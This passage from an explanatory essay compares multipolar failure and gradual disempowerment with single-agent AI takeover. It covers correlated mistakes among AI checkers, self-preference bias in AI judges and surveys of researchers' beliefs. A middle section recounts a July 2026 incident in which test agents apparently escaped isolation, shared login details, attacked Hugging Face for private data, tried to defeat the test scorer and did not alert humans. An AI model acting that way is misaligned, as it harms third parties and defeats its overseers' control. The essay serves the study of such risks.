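where *p* is the share that each misses and *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes. With a correlation of 0.6, this is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 6.4 per cent.

| Correlation between the checkers' mistakes | Faults that both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 |
| 0.3 | 37 |
| 0.6 | 64 |
| 1 (identical) | 100 |

The first checker misses 100 of 1,000 faults. A second checker finds 90 of those 100 if its errors are independent of the first's, but only 36 if the correlation between their errors is 0.6.

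Adding similar checkers may help little. Suppose all the checkers share a single verdict in 60 per cent of cases and judge independently in the rest, so that any two have a correlation of 0.6. If each misses 10 per cent of faults, ten together still miss about 6 per cent, because in most cases the other nine only repeat the first one's verdict.

*Scaling Sameness*, from Australia's Gradient Institute, pointed out that this kind of failure looks like success. When five AI systems approve a decision, a manager has reason to trust it if the systems are independent, but similar systems can all approve the same wrong decision. *Scaling Sameness* suggested treating unanimous agreement on an unusual or ambiguous question as a possible warning sign.

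Another paper called *Institutional AI* (2026), on collusion between AI sellers, reports that Bisconti and colleagues concluded that correlated failure can also happen when every agent follows its instructions. It also reports their warning that the systems supervising other agents could collude too.

### How similar are the models' mistakes?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models' answers are. They began with an existing measure called error consistency:

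(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

By this measure, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Accurate models often agree because they are usually right, so the formula corrects for the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. Two independent checkers that are each right 90 per cent of the time agree on 82 per cent of cases. The checkers with a correlation of 0.6 agree on 92.8 per cent, so their error consistency is (92.8 − 82) / (100 − 82), which is 0.6.

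Goel and colleagues instead counted two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and they took account of the probability each model gave to every possible answer. On their scale, zero means that two models agree as much as independent models of the same accuracy would, and higher values mean that they make more of the same mistakes.

They then tested whether AI judges favour models like themselves. They gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions from 14 fields, each both as multiple choice and as an open question. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how accurate each model was and how much it resembled each judge. Nine models then judged the open answers without seeing the correct ones. In one case, a judge from the Qwen family marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41 per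 cent on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51 per cent.

The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the marks it received averaged 0.84 across all the judges. That figure overstates the bias, since better models tend to resemble good judges and also deserve better marks. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

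Differences between models can also be useful. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained small models on a task, then had them label training examples for larger models that had not been trained on it. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 per cent, above their teachers' 79.2 per cent. They improved most on tasks where their mistakes had initially differed most from their teachers'.

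The study's most worrying finding for AI oversight is that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. If this pattern continues, AI checkers will become less independent while people depend on them more, because mistakes will be harder to spot.

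The study used only multiple-choice questions, and its models are much older than the leading ones of 2026. It does not show why the mistakes converge, though it found that harder questions explained little of the trend and that an unusual model design might not be enough to prevent it.

Gradient Institute described a larger study of more than 350 models, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. On a test with four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time, so the figure shows that models share particular errors. The largest and most accurate models were again the most similar. The 60 per cent measures how often two models agree once both have failed, not how often both fail. It is therefore different from the correlation of 0.6 in the checker example, and can't be put into the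 formula to calculate how many faults two models would both miss.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

These studies compared models that answered questions separately. In a July 2026 test, OpenAI's agents could also influence one another. The company ran tens of thousands of agents at once, with some of its usual safeguards switched off, to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to use a particular weakness to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake.

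OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but some found a way to leave messages in a shared system. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, seeking material there that might help them. They gained access to parts of its live systems and to private data.

OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed the incident two days later. According to OpenAI, a security tool had flagged unusual activity on 27 June, and staff had traced it to agents in the same kind of test, which were already passing messages to one another. The employees on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

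On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page account and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives more detail on what the agents appeared to want. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. They used AI to sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment, and an agent could have more than one reason.

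| Apparent reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the program that scored the test, or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| To look around in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
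| To help other agents | 21 |

Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without doing it. But they had read a research paper about the test and believed that the scorer would examine their records and reject such answers. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to get past a check that OpenAI was not running.

The agents divided up the work. One sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others recruited agents for experiments likely to end the recruits' own chances of passing. Some recruits hesitated and then agreed, writing that the information would help the "collective". METR saw no sign of agents leaving the useful work to others while they concentrated on their own tasks.

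Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting people, but none that did.

METR's researchers had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also taken part in the attack. They acknowledged that misleading analysis from the model would have been hard to detect. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that a model may also overlook faults in the work of a similar one. The figures for messages and participants are fairly solid, but the classification of motives is weaker evidence, and METR had no time to inspect it in detail.

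### Similar agents failing together, or one agent in many copies?

The incident could plausibly have been a small multipolar failure, in which agents with the same training and the same problem made the same bad choices, and the attack grew out of their interaction without anyone intending it. Or the copies may have acted as a single agent spread over many computers, which would be a reason to take the older danger of a single-agent takeover more seriously.

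OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed the incident mainly to one internal research model. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity.

Several things the agents did fit the idea of a single agent. They gave up their own chances for one another, and more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board before the attack took off quickly joined it. They also understood messages that seemed too short for an outsider to understand. METR suggested this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

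But the agents did not act as a single unit. They sometimes duplicated work, argued, or spread false predictions, and a few refused to do things that others were doing. Nearly all of the 100 that METR examined appeared to join for information that could help them pass the test, and helping others ranked last among their apparent motives. There is no evidence that they shared a plan beyond the test. The agent that had assigned the most work apparently lost interest in Hugging Face when nothing there seemed likely to help with its task.

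The incident is also hard to call a multipolar failure because it had an identifiable main cause. Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reserves the multi-agent category for harm that cannot be traced to a single agent. No single copy caused the attack, but one company owned all the agents, wrote the test, and trained the model that carried out most of the attack. This is far from the many-owner situation that worried Critch, and closer to Christiano's view that misaligned machines are the problem. OpenAI seems to have reached a similar conclusion, since CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company judged the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security.

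Communication explains much of the scale of the cheating. Without it, agents might have tried to cheat separately, but only a few would have found anything useful. Instead, one agent found working login details and shared them, and hundreds of others could then join in. A correlation between checkers measures how often they fail in the same way, but it doesn't account for one agent sharing a discovery with all the others.

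The habit of communicating may have a shared cause. Agents in training had been leaving one another messages since May, and OpenAI trained the internal model during that period. On 6 July, the company erased the accumulated messages. Within two days, agents had set up two new message boards, and the agent that started the second did not know about the first. This suggests that the model tended to seek out its copies. But METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, and other agents might have done the same simply because the tasks were impossible and a shared system was available.

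An experiment could help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could give the same tasks to copies that cannot communicate and count how many try to break into outside systems. They could then let the copies communicate, and later add models from other developers. If most copies attacked outside systems even when alone, the main problem would be a shared flaw. If they did so only when they could communicate, their interaction would matter more than the traits of individual copies. METR could not run this experiment because its researchers had no access to the internal model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers no longer had access either.

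If the main danger is that similar agents fail together, firms can use different models, keep some human checks, and limit how freely agents communicate. But the driving experiment shows that agents with different habits may coordinate badly on tasks where people want them to cooperate. If instead copies tend to act as one, the priority is to align each widely used model, and the number of copies becomes a measure of power. A close race between developers would then give less protection than it seems to, because a model only slightly better than its rivals could still run most of the world's agents.

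Models from different developers might restrain one another, or they might cooperate. The two models that took part in the July attack both came from OpenAI, so the attack is weak evidence about whether rival companies' agents would have cooperated. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last.

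## How far attention has shifted since 2020

People wrote more about multipolar failure and gradual disempowerment in 2026 than in 2020. But interest in every kind of AI risk grew over those years, so the increase alone does not show that these scenarios gained attention relative to the older story of a single-agent takeover. Suppose researchers published 100 papers on AI catastrophe in 2020, 10 of them about multipolar failure, and 1,000 in 2026, 80 of them about multipolar failure. The number of papers about multipolar failure would have grown eightfold, but their share would have fallen from 10 to 8 per cent.

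Attention can also mean mentions, research, money and staff, or beliefs about how likely a scenario is. Each needs separate evidence. Journalists may often mention a scenario that hardly anyone studies. A funder may pay for research on a scenario it thinks unlikely because nobody else is working on it. Researchers may come to find a scenario more likely without publishing anything about it.

### What researchers believed in August 2020

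The best starting point for tracking researchers' beliefs is an online survey by Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 answered. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate the probability of each of five scenarios. They could also assign some probability to "other scenarios".

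| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world |
| Second half of "What failure looks like" | Many AI systems, trained by accident to seek influence, fail people catastrophically |
| First half of "What failure looks like" | AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some influence over the future |
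| War | Humans fight a war that would not have become an existential catastrophe without AI |
| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe |

The median answer was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of the five scenarios and 20 per cent for other scenarios. The averages were higher, between 15 and 18 per cent for each of the five and 25 per cent for the rest.

Three of the scenarios involve several AI systems or several states. Their average probabilities add up to roughly 45 to 54 per cent, against 15 to 18 per cent for the single hostile system. The sum is rough because Clarke, Carlier and Schuett told respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so each average may come from a slightly different group. If the scenarios are grouped by misalignment instead, Bostrom's belongs with both of Christiano's, and the median respondent gave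 those three a total of 50 per cent.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed researchers whose concern already lay mostly outside Bostrom's superintelligence scenario, seven months before Critch published the Production Web. They pointed out that this scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others, although respondents found them about equally likely. Some of the later growth in writing about multipolar failure may therefore reflect beliefs that researchers held by 2020.

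Respondents disagreed a lot, even though the medians were similar. A quarter of respondents gave the superintelligence scenario 5 per cent or less, and a quarter gave it 20 per cent or more. For every scenario, at least one person answered 70 per cent or higher. Nearly two-thirds gave 10 per cent or less to at least three scenarios. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, rating it at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

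The survey's most direct evidence of a change is that 69 per cent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since they entered the field. This relies on memory, and the estimates would probably have fallen even if nobody had found the scenario less convincing. Almost all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Someone who entered the field in 2015 knowing only the superintelligence scenario would have had to lower its probability as others appeared.

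The survey has other weaknesses. All the respondents worked on AI safety or governance, and 44 per cent of those invited did not reply. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett published only a shortened version of the results and said they would do many things differently if they ran it again. "Other scenarios" had the highest median, so the list left out much of what people were worried about. Most of the extra scenarios respondents described had no public write-up.

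Scott Alexander discussed the results in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He reported that the median respondent put the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10 per cent, with individual answers from 0.1 to 100 per cent. Multiplying that median by the average share for superintelligence gives a 1.5 to 1.8 per cent chance of a superintelligence catastrophe. Alexander was surprised that war and misuse did not rank higher, since people could kill one another with AI before anyone built a superintelligence. He concluded that concerns had "diversified a lot over the past few years", which places at least part of the shift before 2021.

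### Reviews and taxonomies, 2022 to 2024

In November 2022, members of DeepMind's safety team published two reviews of the threat models in the literature. They divided the paths to catastrophe into misaligned systems that seek power and harmful interactions among multiple systems. Critch's story belongs in the second group, so by then researchers at a leading laboratory treated multipolar failure as one of the field's standard scenarios. But the team broadly agreed on misaligned power-seeking as its own threat model.

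In 2023, Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published TASRA, a taxonomy that classifies large-scale risks from AI by who is accountable for them. Its six types are diffusion of responsibility, effects that are bigger than expected, effects that are worse than expected, wilful indifference, criminal weaponization and state weaponization. The Production Web, a story from Critch's 2021 post, is a clear case of the first type. TASRA turned the absence of a culprit, a feature of some stories in that post, into a category that a regulator or risk manager could look up.

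By September 2025, some lists of major risks included gradual as well as sudden loss of control. Chin chose gradual loss of control as one of six commonly discussed catastrophic risks and wrote that people increasingly regarded it as a credible threat. He included sudden loss of control because leading AI companies typically test their models for the capabilities behind it, a reason he did not apply to the gradual kind. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which many governments back, also draws a distinction, treating loss of control as a malfunction of AI systems and discussing risks to human autonomy separately, alongside effects on jobs.

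Some researchers had changed their estimates much more than these lists suggest. Critch raised his estimate of the probability of extinction through what he called industrial dehumanisation from at least 10 per cent in 2021 to 50 per cent in October 2024. But he had invented the best-known story of this kind and had argued for years that it deserved more study, so his estimate is a poor guide to what other researchers thought.

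### Research and people since 2025

The 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment gave researchers a name and a text to cite. Zvi Mowshowitz had been trying to make a similar argument "for a while now, with little success". He welcomed the paper in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, under the heading "We Finally Have a Good Paper". He still thought things could go wrong earlier and faster in other ways, especially if developers failed to align a superintelligence at the first attempt.

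Other academic work appeared at about the same time. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) lists three 2025 publications consecutively in its references: the preprint of *Gradual Disempowerment*, the journal version of Kasirzadeh's paper on accumulative risk, and Adam Bales's "A polycrisis threat model for AI". Bales, a philosopher, had also written about AI takeover, so his work counts towards both families.

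In the summer of 2025, four of the paper's six authors mentored GideonF, who wrote about the subject on the ML Alignment and Theory Scholars programme, which trains people for AI safety research. GideonF's *The many paths to permanent disempowerment* describes the literature on gradual disempowerment as "small but growing". That seems fair, though it comes from someone whose mentors had written the main paper.

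The same small group has drawn in other people through workshops. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Duvenaud and his colleagues held the first on 14 July 2025 with the institute's support. The organisers' *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* lists 13 talks. Carlsmith, whose 2021 report set out the case for worrying about power-seeking AI, spoke about whether anyone with other goals could compete with beings that use every resource to copy themselves as fast as possible.

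Two other speakers disagreed about how competition between states affects their citizens. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, presented work with Dafoe on how competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell of the Centre for the Governance of AI replied with a model in which two competing states can reach a stable situation that preserves their citizens' welfare. If that result also held for real states, a world with two great powers might be safer for ordinary people than one with many.

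Duvenaud concluded from the workshop that nobody had described an especially plausible way for human interests to survive once AI systems can do most human work. He worried that holding a conference would make people think experts had the problem under control.

The organisers held a second workshop in San Diego on 3 December 2025 and scheduled a third in Berkeley for 23 and 24 May 2026. The third workshop's announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, lists Critch, Christiano and Krueger among the speakers, so several participants in the earlier debates were still working on these questions. Christiano's topic was "A typical, reasonably-good future".

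These events are weak evidence of how likely the participants thought a takeover was. The announcement of the second, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, told applicants to assume that people would be able to control or align advanced AI, and then to ask what would happen next. A researcher who expected a takeover could still take part on those terms.

### Money and staff

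There is less evidence about money. 80,000 Hours gave gradual disempowerment its own problem profile and named four organisations where someone might work on it: Kulveit's research group, Forethought Research, Rethink Priorities and the funder Coefficient Giving. Such a profile can draw new people into a field, but 80,000 Hours labelled this one "exploratory", said it was very uncertain how likely the scenarios were, and guessed that research to understand the problem better would be the most useful work. Listing Coefficient Giving as a possible employer does not show how much it spends on the subject.

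The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gives some idea of where people in the field want resources to go. In it, 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in February 2026 rated several areas from −2 (much less effort) to +2 (much more).

| Area | Average rating |
|---|---|
| People using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship | +0.78 |
| "Better futures" work | +0.51 |
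| Takeover by misaligned AI | −0.14 |

The last figure is surprising coming from people who worry about existential risk, but it does not mean that they had turned to gradual disempowerment. The area with the strongest support also concerns takeover, by a human group using AI that obeys it. Respondents were judging whether effort should rise or fall from its present level, so someone who thinks a misaligned takeover is the greatest danger might still answer "less" if many people already work on it. The negative average came almost entirely from people who did not expect AI to be able to do more than 90 per cent of jobs until after 2032. Those who expected it sooner leaned towards more work on misaligned takeover.

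In the comments, a commenter signing as Jan objected that the organisers had invited people from a particular group of institutions and recommended memos about human takeover before polling attendees. He guessed that the attendees represented about 30 per cent of thinking on existential risk. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. Another commenter listed the groups that a broader survey would need to include. One of these, on "multi-agent/sociopolitical safety", was not yet very well defined, which would also make its staff or budget difficult to count.

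### News coverage

In early 2025, technology journalists reported on *Gradual Disempowerment* soon after it appeared. The Decoder's *Study warns* called the danger a "lesser-known existential risk". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, interviewed Duvenaud for its podcast episode *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*, which addressed people already interested in the subject.

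By October 2026 the idea had reached much larger audiences. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* explained it through a hammer company whose owner likes the workers but has to replace them with robots because a competitor already has. The article also quoted Kulveit on states that no longer need their citizens. Jay Chooi, who founded a company that tracks robotics progress, told CBS that gradual disempowerment was his top concern.

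CBS also interviewed Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at Hugging Face, who recommended that developers and companies build in "strategic friction", or steps at which a person has to stop and think. She was mainly concerned that people will lose skills they do not practise. Her involvement suggests that the subject had spread beyond people who worry about extinction, since losing those skills would matter even if no catastrophe followed.

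The same month, New York Times columnist Ezra Klein asked readers to imagine a button that would make China far more advanced and powerful than the United States while making Americans richer than ever. Americans would get new medicines, cheap energy and machines to do their work, but they would never regain control. Klein said technology enthusiasts wanted a more extreme version of this bargain, with AI in China's place. The Bulgarian site Taralej published a translation of his column. According to a summary by Fakti.bg, Klein thought a gradual loss of control through many separate decisions was more likely than a moment when machines turn on people.

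Attention has clearly grown in absolute terms. In 2020 the discussion took place mostly on blogs and specialist forums, and since then a national broadcaster and a well-known columnist have covered it. But 21 months after the paper came out, CBS still wrote its headline for readers who had not heard of the idea. Chooi told CBS that many people were talking about rogue AI, while the prospect of AI taking over simply by automating everything had not entered "the mainstream consciousness".

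### The takeover story also gained attention

Two of the most widely discussed works on AI risk in 2025 were about takeover. In April, Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research at a leading American company. In one of its two endings, the systems deceive their developers and eventually kill nearly everyone. The scenario is less unipolar than Bostrom's because the American systems make a deal with their Chinese counterparts, but misaligned systems still take power deliberately.

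In September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. The title became a summary of the whole worry for people outside the field. Karanam's article about a University College London survey of over 4,000 researchers, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, opened with the book's title but reported that most researchers apparently were not concerned.

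In 2026, real events drew attention to rogue AI. The attack on Hugging Face in July gave journalists evidence that agents could act together without permission. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic, warned that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, a Romanian account of a New York Times essay, described transcripts of agents communicating with each other as the most disturbing episodes of the summer. It also mentioned that Barack Obama had called for limits on self-improving autonomous agents, a concern close to Bostrom's original one.

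Some of the same people contributed to both kinds of attention. Coxon went on a television programme to warn about extinction, but also told its host that he believed in a future utopia without jobs. Klein used that exchange to raise the question of gradual loss of control. On his podcast, Klein had also warned that "right now, the AIs are not acting reliably", and The American Conservative's *The Left Is Right About AI* used his remark to introduce a discussion of the Hugging Face attack. Klein wrote and talked about both worries within a few weeks.

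The available coverage suggests that takeover and rogue agents still received more public attention than gradual disempowerment in late 2026, but nobody seems to have counted the articles. A useful count would take the same newspapers and journals every year from 2020 and sort their articles on AI catastrophe by the kind of catastrophe they describe. Searching for scenario names would be misleading, because "gradual disempowerment" became a common term only in 2025. A search would show almost no interest before then, even though Critch and Christiano had written about people slowly losing influence years earlier. The Hugging Face attack would also be hard to classify, since it could reasonably count as many agents interacting or as one misaligned model in many copies.

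### No later survey matches the one from 2020

Several surveys since 2020 have asked about AI catastrophe, but apparently none has repeated the question of how the probability divides among scenarios. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Each received one of three questions about the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. One asked about AI advances in general, another about human inability to control AI systems, and the third about AI advances within the next 100 years. The median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, and between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents gave a chance greater than 10 per cent. Respondents who feared one rogue system could give the same answer as those who feared an economy without people.

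*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) came closer by measuring how convincing AI experts found various threat models. But an expert can find several threat models convincing without thinking them equally likely, so these ratings cannot replace estimates that divide a single total among the threat models.

The 59 attendees of the February 2026 summit gave extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 a median probability of 25 per cent and an average of 34 per cent. The 2020 respondents' median for an AI catastrophe was about 10 per cent. The two groups were different people answering different questions, and the 2026 question also covered catastrophes not caused by AI. The summit attendees also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One said they would not count a future in which human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence, even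 if people as they exist today were gone.

Even a real rise in overall risk would not show that multipolar scenarios made up a larger share of it. If the total rose from 10 to 25 per cent and multipolar scenarios stayed at half of it, their probability would rise from 5 to 12.5 per cent, but so would the combined probability of all other scenarios.

The most detailed recent data come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which reports a Delphi study of 272 experts conducted in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasons before revising their estimates. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would have a catastrophic result within five years, first if organisations and governments carried on as usual and then if they took practical, cost-effective precautions.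 The table gives the five risks most relevant to the two families of scenario.

| Risk | Catastrophe if practices continue | Catastrophe with precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Concentration of power | 18 per cent | 11 per cent |
| AI misalignment | About 17 per cent | 9 per cent |
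| Competitive dynamics | 16.6 per cent | 7 per cent |

The results for competitive dynamics and misalignment are almost equal, but this doesn't show that experts were as worried about Critch's explanation as about Christiano's. Saeri and colleagues defined competitive dynamics as a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems, and such a race could end in a single-agent takeover just as easily as in a Production Web. Dangerous capabilities could likewise cause harm through misuse, misalignment or an accident.

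Their threshold for a catastrophe was also far below extinction, at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy. A bad enough financial crash would count, so the results cannot show whether the experts considered a permanent loss of human control more or less likely than researchers did in 2020.

The precautions reduced the estimate for competitive dynamics by ten percentage points, as much as for any other risk, so the experts seem to have thought that governments and companies could do something about a race. The estimate for concentration of power fell by only seven points. One expert explained that the organisations developing AI are often the ones best placed to profit from it, which makes the process hard to reverse. But Saeri and colleagues warned that larger reductions may partly reflect higher starting points,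 and their study could not separate this effect from how easy the experts thought a risk was to reduce.

Without a matching survey, there is no good evidence that researchers as a group came to find multipolar failure more likely after 2020. Repeating the original questions would take little effort. A new version could keep the five scenarios and add gradual disempowerment, which people in 2020 would have had to put in the first half of Christiano's story or under "other scenarios". It would have to go to both the original respondents and new ones, because the field has grown and its newcomers may differ from the people who joined in 2015.

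### The causes that researchers mention

Researchers who write about these scenarios mention economic deployment and competition most often. CBS quoted Chooi on the "very strong economic pressure, and political pressure" to replace people with machines. 80,000 Hours gives a similar account. MacInnes and Dafoe extend the argument to competition between states.

Writers on multipolar failure and gradual disempowerment cite competition as the reason people might lose control, but that does not explain why researchers became more interested in the possibility. Competition was already central to Critch's 2021 story. Companies' rapid adoption of AI after 2022 may have made that story easier to believe, but few of these writers say this adoption changed their minds. People who fear a takeover also blame competition. One summit attendee wrote that "competition between companies and countries means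 we build superintelligence", and could not see how humans would then keep control of it.

Wide access to similar models is cited less often as an explanation for the shift in attention. At the first workshop on life after advanced AI, Stephen Casper of MIT and the UK's AI Security Institute spoke about the dangers of highly capable open-weight models and ways to reduce them. He was concerned about what people might do with such models once they were widely available. This is a reason to worry about a world with many powerful actors, but it does not show that the spread of these models led researchers to study gradual disempowerment.

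The evidence for doubts about a decisive lead is weaker still. A large majority of the 2020 respondents had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario, but Clarke, Carlier and Schuett cautioned against reading this as a loss of faith in a fast takeoff, because respondents might have thought that another catastrophe would happen first. Kokotajlo publicly explained why he doubted that one project would gain a decisive lead, but he later wrote *AI 2027*, in which machines take over anyway.

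Judging by the workshops, another reason seems to be that some researchers had become more hopeful about alignment, or at least wanted to know what would follow if it succeeded. The summit organisers reported that some attendees thought alignment could be solvable, while others thought current models were already misaligned in ways that would be existentially dangerous if the models were more capable. For the first group, it becomes more urgent to ask who holds power in a world of obedient AI. By autumn 2026, the attack on Hugging Face had given the second group a new argument for working on the AI systems themselves.
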